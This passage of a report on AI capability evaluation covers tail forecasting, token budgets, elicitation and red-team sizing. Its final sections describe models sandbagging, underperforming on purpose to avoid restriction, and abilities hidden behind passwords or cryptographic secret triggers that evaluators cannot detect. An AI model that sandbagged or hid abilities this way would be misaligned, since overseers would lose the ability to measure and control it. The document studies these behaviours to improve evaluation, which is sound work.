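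### Forecasting from the extreme tail

A second approach requires only a regular pattern among the highest results, not smooth settings. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for developers who test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. For each query, the method measures the probability that a single output shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving harmful information it should refuse to give. This resembles p₁(c), the chance of success on one task under one configuration, but here the part that varies is the query's wording.

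Suppose the top 1% of queries have a probability of at least 10⁻³, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻². The size of the exponent has fallen from 3 to 2, a factor of two-thirds. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, giving 1.33 for the top 0.01% and 0.89 for the top 0.001%, or probabilities of 5% and 13%. So if the best of 1,000 tested queries worked about 1% of the time, the forecast is that the best of 100,000 will work about 13% of the time.

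In practice, the researchers use the ten highest probabilities instead of two. If p is the probability that the top 1/n of queries reach, they fit the straight line

−ln(−ln p) = A + B × ln n

and extend it to larger n. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that gives this line.

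They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. For harmful information, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error for a safety evaluator. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

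Many of the true probabilities were tiny, so an error that was large in powers of ten could still be small in percentage points. When Jones and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test whether models would choose actions such as seeking power, the average error was 5 percentage points. They also point out that small probabilities add up over many attempts. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of getting at least one is 86%.

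With ordinary sampling, an evaluator needs tens of thousands of outputs to estimate a probability as small as 1 in 10,000. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which misses other answers that would be just as harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of all harmful answers together. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful outputs more often, and then correct for the alteration. An output that the altered model produces 100 times as often as the original counts as one-hundredth of an output. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

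Angell and colleagues then used the same F(y)ᵏ formula as the tuning curve to predict the worst case on queries they had held back. They took 309 harmful requests, had another model reword each one 25 times, and used 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to predict the highest probability of a harmful output among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but this is an easier test than forecasting from 1,000 queries to 90,000, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and almost every request must have had rewordings in both. Their results on wording are more useful to someone evaluating configurations. Innocent rewording often changed the probability of a harmful output by several powers of ten, so testing each request in a single wording gives a poor estimate of the tail.

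Either study's approach can work on configurations only if the untried ones come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users adapt their queries to the model. The highest scores must also follow the same pattern as the scores used for the fit. A rare combination of tool and scaffold that solves nearly every task would break the pattern, and an evaluator could not detect it from the ten best scores in a sample that missed it. Finally, the evaluator has to run enough tasks on each configuration that the ten highest scores are not due to luck.

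The two shapes also lead to different answers for very long searches. The quadratic formula has a ceiling, which may be well below 1, while the straight line lets the highest probability get arbitrarily close to 1 with enough queries. Both could fit the same 200 scores well and still predict different values for the best of 20,000. The evaluator can check them by fitting each to 50 of the 200 results and forecasting the best of the other 150, but this tests only a threefold extrapolation, and the evaluator needs a hundredfold one.

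### Giving the model a larger budget

People who want a better score usually read the failed attempts and fix what went wrong, rather than drawing configurations at random. A skilled opponent may do this very well. The easiest deliberate improvement is to let the model use more tokens, which takes money but no skill.

An evaluator can measure the effect of the token budget without a separate run for each budget. They run every task once with a large budget and record how many tokens the model used before it succeeded. The score at any smaller budget is the share of tasks the model solved within that budget.

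The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured such curves on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One requires 32 steps to take over a company network, and the other requires 7 steps to attack an industrial control system. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and AISI saw no plateau. Going from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Newer models also did more with the same number of tokens. With 10 million, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps of the company attack and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8.

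A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of steps. Suppose a model completes 10 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and 15 with 100 million. Extending the line gives 20 steps with a billion tokens and 25 with ten billion. The line would pass 32 steps at about 250 billion tokens, so it has to bend before then, but the measurements do not show where.

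AISI found a similar pattern on shorter tasks. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in its narrow cybersecurity suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 5 million would have recorded all of these as failures. On the cyber ranges, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have kept improving with more.

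### Whether the gains level off

Other studies found that extra budget brought less and less. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) — 

a study of models that exploit flaws in software — examined what happens when models have to keep working after they try to stop. Continuing brought further successes, but *Stopping Is Not the Limit* reports that the gain from each additional 100 turns shrank as the runs went on.

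Shrinking gains do not mean that a limit is near, because gains from each added token also shrink along AISI's straight line. In the example above, the model gains 1.5 steps when its budget grows from 10 million tokens to 20 million, but only 0.2 when it grows from 90 million to 100 million. To find a real plateau, the evaluator has to compare the gains from equal multiples of the budget, such as doublings. If the last doubling added as much as the one before, the final score is a poor estimate of the maximum.

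Performance sometimes really does plateau as the token budget grows. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compares two models on cybersecurity tasks. Nearly all their successes came within the first 2.5 million tokens, and doubling the budget to 5 million added almost nothing. One of the models regularly ran out of tokens, but it seems to have spent many of them without making progress, so running out doesn't necessarily mean it needed more. METR similarly found that quadrupling the token budget barely helped Claude Code.

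The difference depends partly on the model. AISI found that newer models keep gaining at budgets where older ones gain little, so a plateau measured on last year's model may not apply to this year's. It also depends on the task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, all the models reached a plateau within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. More computing helps most when a model can check its work, for example by running a program or testing an attack, and barely helps when feedback is missing or late.

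The Decoder also reports that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a human expert would take, following a regular curve across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks. A fixed token limit therefore hides more of what a model can do on long tasks than on short ones. AISI caps tokens at 2.5 million when it measures time horizons, because without the cap models would succeed too often for it to calculate one. AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what the models can do, so these time horizons are useful for comparing models but are not estimates of their best performance.

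Even a real plateau may be specific to one scaffold. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* suggests that when a model keeps trying to stop and makes no progress, the scaffold should summarise the history so that the model starts exploring again. If that works, the curve will rise at a budget where it had been flat.

### Forecasts with low and high elicitation

Tokens are easy to count, but the ingenuity that goes into a scaffold has no similar unit, so Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made two forecasts, one for simple scaffolds and one for the best published scaffold. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

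They first predicted how the leading models' ratings, based on users' votes between pairs of answers, would rise over time. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores from those ratings. For January 2026 they forecast a score of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. They expected the high-elicitation score to reach 90% around March 2026 and the low-elicitation score to reach it in January 2028. Neither forecast allowed for models learning to use much larger inference budgets.

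Scores in simple scaffolds rose faster than the low-elicitation forecast. In Liu and Han's 2026 tests on the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved about 82% of the tasks in the simple mini-SWE-agent, a score forecast for 2027. The model scored less than two points higher in the other two scaffolds. An evaluator who assumed that the 29-point gap from 2024 still held would have added it to 82% and predicted 111%.

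GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so the gap has not closed everywhere. A better scaffold can add little on a benchmark where most scaffolds already score above 80%. An allowance for elicitation therefore has to be based on results from recent models on tasks of similar difficulty.

### Whether tests can give an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue against upper bounds on the grounds that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out everything a model can do. They add that models can learn from their prompts. A model that is partly competent at each step of a dangerous task might fail the whole task in every test, then succeed when given a prompt that explains the missing parts. Testing the steps separately would not reveal whether such a prompt exists.

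They are right if an upper bound means a guarantee against every method anyone may invent. The 47-tries calculation shows that 200 tests give only a weak guarantee even against further random draws from the same list. But deciding whether to release a model rarely requires a guarantee. An official could use a forecast such as "there is a 95% chance that nobody who spends less than $1 million in the next year will get this model above 0.80". To produce it, the evaluator would plot the best score against the money spent on elicitation, extend the curve to $1 million, and allow for better scaffolds that people may publish during the year. If the upper end of the forecast crossed the danger threshold, the official would treat the model as dangerous.

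Evaluators can check such forecasts by making them for older models, using only what was known at the time, and counting how often later scores broke the limit. But to show with 95% confidence that the limits fail no more than 5% of the time, an evaluator needs 59 forecasts without a single failure. The forecasts would also have to be independent, and they may not be, because a new scaffold that helps every model could break many of the limits in the same month.

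The evidence for regular gains is strongest for inference budgets, where AISI's curves are smooth over a wide range. It is much weaker for new scaffolds. GPT-4 Turbo first scored 5% on buffer overflows, and a curve fitted to that score would not have predicted the 71% it later reached. An allowance for a jump that large has to be based on how often similar jumps have happened on other tasks, and a few well-known cases are not enough to estimate that frequency.

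Barnett and Thiergart, like Redwood Research, accept that evaluators can assess the risk of misuse if they outperform the attackers. Evaluators may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to retrain it for the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, because attackers can then retrain the model too, and can continue long after the evaluation ends.

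## When users choose the configuration that gets the most from the model

A random sample of configurations gives a good estimate of the average score as long as people use the model in the proportions that the evaluator sampled. But users have reason to switch to configurations that work better. A programmer whose scaffold fails on half her tasks will try another, and somebody planning a crime may keep trying configurations until one works. High-scoring configurations then become more common in use than in the sample, and the true average rises above the estimate.

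### How far a shift in use can move the average

In the earlier example of four scaffolds that average 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.60, the overall average rises from 0.40 to 0.52 if use shifts from an even split to 70% for the best scaffold and 10% for each of the others. For that to happen, 45% of all use has to move, 15% from each of the three weaker scaffolds. Statisticians call this share the total variation distance between the two distributions. If v(c) is the chance that a single draw by the evaluator picks configuration c, and w(c) is that configuration's share of use, then

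total variation distance = ½ × the sum of |w(c) − v(c)| over all configurations

A success rate lies between 0 and 1, so a user who moves from one configuration to another gains at most 1. The overall average therefore can't change by more than the share of use that moves, so the two averages differ by at most the total variation distance. In the example, the limit is 0.45 and the actual change is 0.12. If an evaluator knew that all four scaffolds averaged between 0.20 and 0.60, they could lower the limit to 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18.

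The bound holds for any set of scores, but it is usually too wide to help. It allows for every user who switches configurations going from one that always fails to one that always succeeds, even if configurations that always succeed are extremely rare. Many users can end up in a rare configuration only if it becomes many times more common than it was in the sample.

### The concentration factor

The concentration factor, L, is the largest factor by which users' choices can raise a configuration's share of use above its chance of selection in each of the evaluator's draws. If L is 2, a configuration with a 1% chance of selection in each draw makes up at most 2% of use. For every configuration c, w(c) ≤ L × v(c), where w(c) is its share of use and v(c) is its chance of selection in each draw.

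To find the highest average that L allows, start with the best configuration and assign it as much use as possible, then do the same with the next best, and continue until no use is left to assign. Each configuration takes L times its share of the evaluator's distribution, so the process stops after the top 1/L of that distribution. This gives

highest possible average = mean score of the top 1/L share of configurations

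The formula comes from finance, where investors want to know their average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases. They call this the conditional value at risk, which *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) defines as the expected loss in the tail of the distribution. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that averaging over the worst share α of outcomes gives the same answer as shifting probability toward the worst outcomes as far as possible, when no outcome's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/α. Here α is 1/L, and the tail consists of the highest scores instead of the largest losses.

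Take an invented space in which 89.9% of configurations score 0.37, 10% score 0.67 and 0.1% score 0.95. With equal weights, the average is 0.40. If L is 2, users can crowd into the top half, which contains both of the better groups and some of the worst one:

(0.001 × 0.95 + 0.100 × 0.67 + 0.399 × 0.37) ÷ 0.5 = 0.43

| L | Where all use could end up | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the whole space | 0.40 |
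| 2 | the top 50% | 0.43 |
| 10 | the top 10% | 0.67 |
| 100 | the top 1% | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | the top 0.1% | 0.95 |

When L is 2, up to half of all use can move to other configurations, so the total variation bound alone would allow an average score as high as 0.90. The concentration factor lowers that limit to 0.43 because it accounts for how few high-scoring configurations there are.

An evaluator who doesn't know L can work out how large it would have to be for the average to become dangerous. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, suggest this approach for a related problem, where a model works well on average but may fail a minority of its users. They look for the smallest group size at which the worst-served group of that size still gets acceptable results. In the invented space, if an average of 0.60 would be dangerous, users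 would reach it by making the better configurations about 7.5 times as common as in the sample.

### Users who try several configurations

How people search can limit L. Suppose each user tries k configurations, drawn at random from the evaluator's distribution, and keeps the one that scores best. A user can end up with configuration c only if at least one of the k tries draws it. Each try draws c with probability v(c), so the chance that at least one does is at most k × v(c). The configuration's share of use is therefore at most k times its share of the evaluator's distribution, so L is at most k. This limit holds however users pick among their k tries, even if a lucky run makes a mediocre configuration look best.

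*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probabilities for the same kind of choice, in which a language model writes several answers and a program keeps the highest-rated one. Applied to configurations with no tied scores, the result is that a configuration c is the best of k draws with probability aᵏ − bᵏ, where a is the chance that one draw scores no higher than c, and b is the chance that it scores lower. When each configuration is a tiny part of the space, choosing the best of k draws multiplies the probability of getting c by about k × aᵏ⁻¹, as in a formula for continuous distributions in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026). With ten draws, this factor is almost 10 for the very best configurations but only 0.02 for one with a median score.

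So the average usually stays below the limit. If everyone in the invented space keeps the best of ten random tries, the average is 0.57 and the limit is 0.67. With 1,000 tries, the average is 0.85 and the limit is 0.95.

If users try different numbers of configurations, L is at most the average number they try. Suppose 99% of users take the first configuration they draw and 1% try 1,000. The average number of tries is about 11, and the average score over all use rises by less than 0.01. That increase matters little to a company forecasting how often its customers will succeed. But the 1% average 0.85, and they may be the only users a safety evaluator is worried about.

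Experienced users also don't choose configurations at random. If an engineer knows enough to consider only the best tenth, she is ten times as likely to pick each of those configurations as someone drawing at random. If she tries five of them, L can be as high as 50.

### How many tests a given L requires

In the invented space, 200 random tests miss the top group entirely 82% of the time. A typical sample might contain 180 configurations that score 0.37 and 20 that score 0.67. An evaluator who treated this sample as the whole space would put the highest possible average for L = 1,000 at 0.67, when it is 0.95.

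The evaluator can allow for what the sample missed. By the earlier calculation of the unseen tail, up to 1.5% of the evaluator's distribution may score above the best of 200 tests, at 95% confidence. If all of that share scored 1 and users crowded into it, then, ignoring rerun noise, the upper limit on the average would be

0.67 + 0.33 × 0.0149 × L

until it reaches 1. The limit is 0.72 for L = 10 and 0.92 for L = 50, and above L = 67 it is 1, which tells the evaluator nothing. Since the unseen share is about 3/n after n tests, an evaluator needs roughly 3 × L tests to get any upper limit below 1.

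L grows quickly when users can choose freely. In the million-configuration example, suppose the evaluator weights every configuration equally. If all users switch to the best scaffold but leave the other nine choices as they were, that scaffold becomes four times as common, so L is 4. Each further choice on which all users switch to the best option multiplies L by four.

| Choices users control | L | Tests needed for an upper limit below 1 | Cost at $50 a test |
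|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11 | $550 |
| 2 | 16 | 47 | $2,350 |
| 3 | 64 | 191 | $9,550 |
| 4 | 256 | 766 | $38,300 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | about 3.1 million | about $157 million |

In the last row, the top 1/L of the space is a single configuration, so the highest possible average is the maximum. Random sampling now takes three times as many runs as testing every configuration once. The number of runs again grows exponentially, but with the number of choices that users control rather than the number that exist. If a product lets its customers change only the prompt and the token limit, with four options for each, L is 16 however many other settings the company's engineers have, so it is useful for an evaluator to find out what users can't change.

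The table also leaves out scaffolds that users write themselves. The evaluator could not have drawn them, so v(c) is 0 for each of them, and no finite L allows for anyone using them.

### A test team in place of the users

Instead of sampling, the evaluator can have a red team search for the highest score in the users' place, as Redwood Research proposes using a red team in place of attackers. This approach assumes that the team is at least as skilled as the users, does at least as much work, has access to the same methods, and tests the model under the conditions in which people will use it.

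Getting the most from a model takes subject knowledge as well as skill with language models. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious users differ in how well they apply elicitation techniques, whether they know the subject well enough to write good prompts and judge the answers, and how much computing they can afford. An engineer who builds excellent scaffolds may not notice that a model's laboratory plan is wrong, and a biologist who would notice may never have built a scaffold. A team standing in for a group that includes both kinds of people therefore needs both engineers and subject experts.

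AISI uses its elicitation experiments to relate what a model can do to the skills and resources of different types of user. The same model can score higher for an expert with a large computing budget than for a novice with a chat window. The difference may be large. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times as much compute would have. To keep careless work from causing low scores, AISI tells researchers in its checklist to run a pilot, fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help.

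METR has proposed aiming for the score that people could plausibly reach with a moderate amount of further work. Under its guidelines, the evaluator improves the set-up on practice tasks, runs the real test and then sorts the failures. If a user could easily have fixed the problem, such as a scaffold that cut off the instructions, the evaluator fixes it or counts the task as a success. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical idea, the task still counts as a failure. When attackers might obtain the weights, the elicitation should include retraining. METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses and had not tested whether failures really divide this way. It suggests having a second team try to beat the first team's score, which would at least expose a weak search for the best set-up.

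Nobody can check the skill premise without knowing who the users are. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared how twelve AI developers' safety policies described the people who might misuse their models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company Magic was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no actors at all. Under Microsoft's policy, the effort put into elicitation should reflect the resources of the relevant actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates such policies, gave this part 75% and recommended more detail about the resources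 Microsoft assumes those actors have.

Zhang proposes that evaluators describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would let an outsider compare the red team with the attackers it represents, though not exactly, because teams with similar attributes may still get different results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team's membership, its instructions, the number of rounds it plays and the tools its model can use affect what it finds.

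### How much work is enough

If a team testing a model makes as many tries as the users, and both sides draw configurations at random from the same space, each side is equally likely to find the highest score. One of the attacker profiles that Zhang takes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, is a single security professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000, which pays for up to 200 tries at $50 each. To reduce the chance that an attacker making 200 tries finds the highest score to 5%, the team has to make 19 times as many, or 3,800, which cost $190,000.

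If one success anywhere is enough to do damage, the team has to compete with all the attackers together. A hundred such professionals could make 20,000 tries, and the team would need 380,000 tries, or $19 million, to keep their combined chance of beating its best result at 5%. Redwood Research rightly compares its red team with all the likely lone terrorists combined, not with one of them. Real teams don't choose configurations at random, and a team that learns more from each failure than its opponents do can manage with fewer tries. But the calculation shows why a team that is only as good as the users runs a large risk of underestimating what they can do.

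Users can get much more from the model when they share their results. Suppose 1,000 people each try ten configurations from the invented space. Working alone, each has about a 1% chance of finding one of the configurations that score 0.95, and their scores average 0.57. If they post their results in a forum, their 10,000 combined tries will almost certainly include one of those configurations, which everyone can then copy, raising the average to 0.95. Most of these people may be hobbyists with no bad intentions, but an attacker who reads the forum still benefits from their work.

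Sharing also affects the bound on L. When people search separately, the differences between their searches average out, and no configuration becomes much more than k times as common as in the sample. But if everyone copies the same discovery, a single configuration can account for all use. The limit based on 10,000 tries then applies to the average over all the ways the search might have gone, not to the particular result people end up sharing.

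### Published methods and changing conditions

Redwood Research argues that sharing gives attackers no advantage, because the team can read the forum too. When hobbyists publish a better scaffold, the team gets it at the same time as the attackers. An evaluator can also pay for unpublished ideas. In November 2024, AISI offered a bounty for new scaffolds to help it assess dangerous capabilities.

A test team is a less convincing substitute for opponents who keep their methods secret. A criminal group might have a private scaffold, and a government might have hundreds of specialists whose work never becomes public, so a test team is a much more convincing substitute for amateurs than for a state. Zhang reports that even after extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass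 destruction.

The remaining premise is that conditions stay the same after the test. Redwood Research limits its argument to deployments in which the model and its surroundings are fixed, and real ones rarely are. Someone may publish a new scaffold a month after the test. Even without a new scaffold, users can go beyond the tested conditions by buying more compute, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the effect of doing so. If prices fall by half, users can buy twice as much compute as the team assumed for the same money.

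If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict access if the score reaches a dangerous level. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer restrict access, and Zhang points out that it also can't monitor use, update safeguards or recall the model. Users also keep searching after the team has stopped. Suppose a team makes 19,000 random tries before release, and users make 1,000 a month afterwards. The chance that users hold the highest score is 5% after one month and 39% after a year, even if nobody invents a better way to search.

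Keeping a model's weights secret can help limit its use to tested conditions, but people can avoid those limits once a similar model is openly available. On cyber tasks, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A developer that restricts access to a closed model because of a dangerous score may have less than a year before attackers can get similar capabilities from an open model that nobody can withdraw.

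## When the model's own hidden choices decide its score

Even a test team that tries everything users will try can miss a high score if the model reacts to something the team never thought to vary. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, a reaction nobody intended. A dishonest developer could also train a model to hide an ability from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions. And a model might do badly on purpose, for instance because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance in an evaluation sandbagging.

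In all these cases, a variable inside the model acts as part of the configuration, although the evaluator can neither see it nor set it. If the variable can be 0 or 1, configuration c has two scores, S(c, 0) and S(c, 1), and the evaluator measures a mixture of them:

S(c) = (1 − q) × S(c, 0) + q × S(c, 1)

Here q is the share of runs in which the variable is 1. If q differs between testing and use, the measured score will be wrong for users, even if the evaluator ran the same configuration they do.

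More varied tests may reveal an accidental reaction, but they may not reveal sandbagging, because whether a model sandbags can depend on whether it detects signs of a test. An evaluator who draws configurations at random from customers' real requests still has to run them in a test. If the model can distinguish that test from real use, the guarantees for random samples cover only its behavior in tests.

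### How wrong the estimate can be

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates the error in an evaluator's estimate when the hidden variable depends on a feature of the input. Suppose a model scores 0.40 on ordinary requests and 0.90 on requests that contain a particular company's file header. The header appears in a share e = 0.001 of the evaluator's tests and a share d = 0.60 of real use. The score gap is G = 0.50, so the true average in use is about 0.70.

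A second model scores 0.40 with or without the header, so its true average is 0.40, which is d × G = 0.30 below the first model's. The two models behave identically on any test without the header. The chance that m random tests all lack the header is (1 − e)ᵐ, or 82% for 200 tests. When that happens, the evaluator can't tell which model they have, so their method must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 0.40 would be 0.30 too low for the first model. An estimate of 0.55 would be wrong by 0.15 for either model, and any other estimate would be further off for one of them.

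Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error on at least one of the two models is at least

(dG ÷ 4) × (1 − e)ᵐ

which is 0.06 in the example. The argument above gives dG ÷ 2 in place of dG ÷ 4, so the true minimum is at least 0.12.

On average, the evaluator needs 1 ÷ e = 1,000 tests to see the header for the first time. For a 95% chance of seeing it, they need ln 20 ÷ e, or about 3,000. At $0.25 per test, 3,000 tests cost $750, but if the header appeared in one test per million, the same 95% chance would cost $750,000.

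The tests could also include the header without anyone noticing its effect. About three of the 3,000 tests would contain it, adding one or two successes to a total of about 1,200, which typically varies by 27 through chance alone. Srivastava avoids this problem by assuming that the feature changes the model's output so completely that a single occurrence reveals it.

For evaluators who choose each test in light of earlier results, Srivastava proves a much smaller bound, (eG ÷ 4) × (1 − me), which is 0.0001 in the example. The proof scatters the triggering inputs at random, so every test has the same chance of hitting one, however the evaluator chooses it. But users then hit them just as rarely, so the hidden behaviour hardly affects the average. The theorem shows that no strategy finds such inputs faster than chance, but not that an evaluator who adapts will miss a feature that is rare in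 tests and common in use.

A large gap can survive clever testing if somebody in the deployment holds a secret. Srivastava describes a model that changes its behaviour when two strings in the input match under a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse without a key. Whoever holds the key can put a matching pair into every request, which makes d equal to 1, while an evaluator without it will almost certainly never find a match. The evaluator must also be unable to run the calculation forwards, or they could pick one string and compute the other. This warning applies to people who deliberately build a secret switch into a model, since a model that picked up an odd habit in ordinary training would have no such key.

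### What access to the model's internals adds

An evaluator who can look inside the model may not have to wait for the feature to appear. A probe is a small program that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the hidden variable is 0 or 1. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time for each value and reports a 1 on 58% of real requests. If d is the share of real requests on which the variable is actually 1, then 0.58 = 0.9d + 0.1(1 − d), so d is 0.60. The evaluator now knows that a value of 1 is common in use, though rare in the tests, and can examine the requests where the probe reports it.

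However, the probe needs a sample of real requests. An evaluator who has such a sample and can score the model's answers could average the scores instead, and by Hoeffding's inequality 185 of them would give a margin of 0.10. Srivastava's method with this probe requires over 15,000 real requests and as many tests for the same margin. Its correction for the probe's mistakes is also biased. If a tenth of the sampled inputs have the feature, and the model always fails with it and never without it, the method estimates the failure rate with the feature as 0.56 instead of 1. The preprint has a single author, and this part seems lightly checked, since Srivastava derives a smaller sample size in the proof and then withdraws it. The bound for random tests is more reliable because it follows from a short argument that anyone can check.

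That bound still describes a worst case. It assumes that, without the feature, the model behaves exactly like one with no hidden behavior, and Srivastava acknowledges that ordinary trained models may not contain such a variable. Real features also tend to be things an evaluator could list, such as the language, the date or the format of a file. If a balanced design includes file format as a choice with two options, each option will occur in half the runs. A company that tests on its own customers' requests has e = d, and with d = 0.60, a sample of ten tests would miss the header about one time in 10,000. The bound matters most to an outside evaluator who doesn't know how people use the model and hasn't thought of the feature.

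### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in models to test whether those abilities could be recovered. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password measures how much ability there is to recover, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. They then tried to reach that score without the password on programming problems, maths problems, explanations of bugs in code and the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

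On tasks with long answers, further fine-tuning on a single demonstration of a good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because its one-letter answers carry much less information than a whole program. For bug explanations, scores rose quickly but stopped well short of the password score, probably because the model could not imitate the demonstrations closely.

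The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, ended up better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. Training on more of these answers didn't help. An evaluator whose experts are worse at a task than the model could therefore train the model on thousands of their answers and still underestimate its ability.

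If evaluators can recognise a good answer but can't write one, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds of 640 attempts and trained the model on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and bug explanations. It did worse on maths, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely found correct solutions. A locked model that succeeds on one attempt in 100,000, for example, has only a 27% chance of producing any success to reward in 32,000 attempts.

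Training on demonstrations from one branch of maths also unlocked the other branches, even when each had its own password. Training on a kind of problem that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the others, so an evaluator can't count on training on harmless tasks to restore performance on dangerous ones.

Fine-tuning may hide an ability only superficially, which would make the hidden abilities in these experiments unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with tiny models on a toy task. They could still unlock models that had learned the password rule from the start of training, but this took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that had learned it by fine-tuning. The larger models had also received special training in the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover than a skill that a model chooses to hide.

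### An audit with sandbaggers among the models

Recovering an ability is easier when the evaluator knows it is there. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an exercise led by AISI, a red team prepared five models and a blue team of three or four people tried to identify which were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B trained to imitate a much smaller model unless they received a password. The other three were not sandbagging, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

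The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It then had another 80 in which it could also train the models. The table shows the team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really did | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagged on security puzzles | 93% | 49% |
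| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly without training and two with training. Calling all five honest would have got three right. The team probably overstated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to catch a sandbagger, but it also wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. Yew was a copy of the small model the team used as its honest reference, with added layers that did nothing. The team expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size and read its ordinary mistakes as signs of deceit.

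Prompts were a poor way to identify sandbaggers because they also raised honest models' scores, even when the prompts had nothing to do with the task. Probes trained to detect deception gave high readings on Cedar across many tasks, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered high readings, and the team didn't trust the probes. After the game, the researchers added random noise to the sandbaggers' weights. The best noisy version improved scores by an average of 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% on tasks where they were not, a difference too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger.

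Training was much more effective. The blue team took one transcript in which a stronger model solved a task, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly and kept the version that improved most. Cedar then did better than it had with its password. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security puzzles, but the researchers tried it afterwards and Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the demonstration must have done more than remove the sandbagging. Training also raised Baobab's score on a hard science exam by 10 points and the honest reference model's score on some reasoning tasks by 10. Some of these gains may be luck, since the team kept the best of many versions. A rise in score after training is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. The cause of the rise matters less to an evaluator who wants an upper bound, because the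 higher score is safer to use either way. So Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train away any possible sandbagging without waiting until they can detect it.

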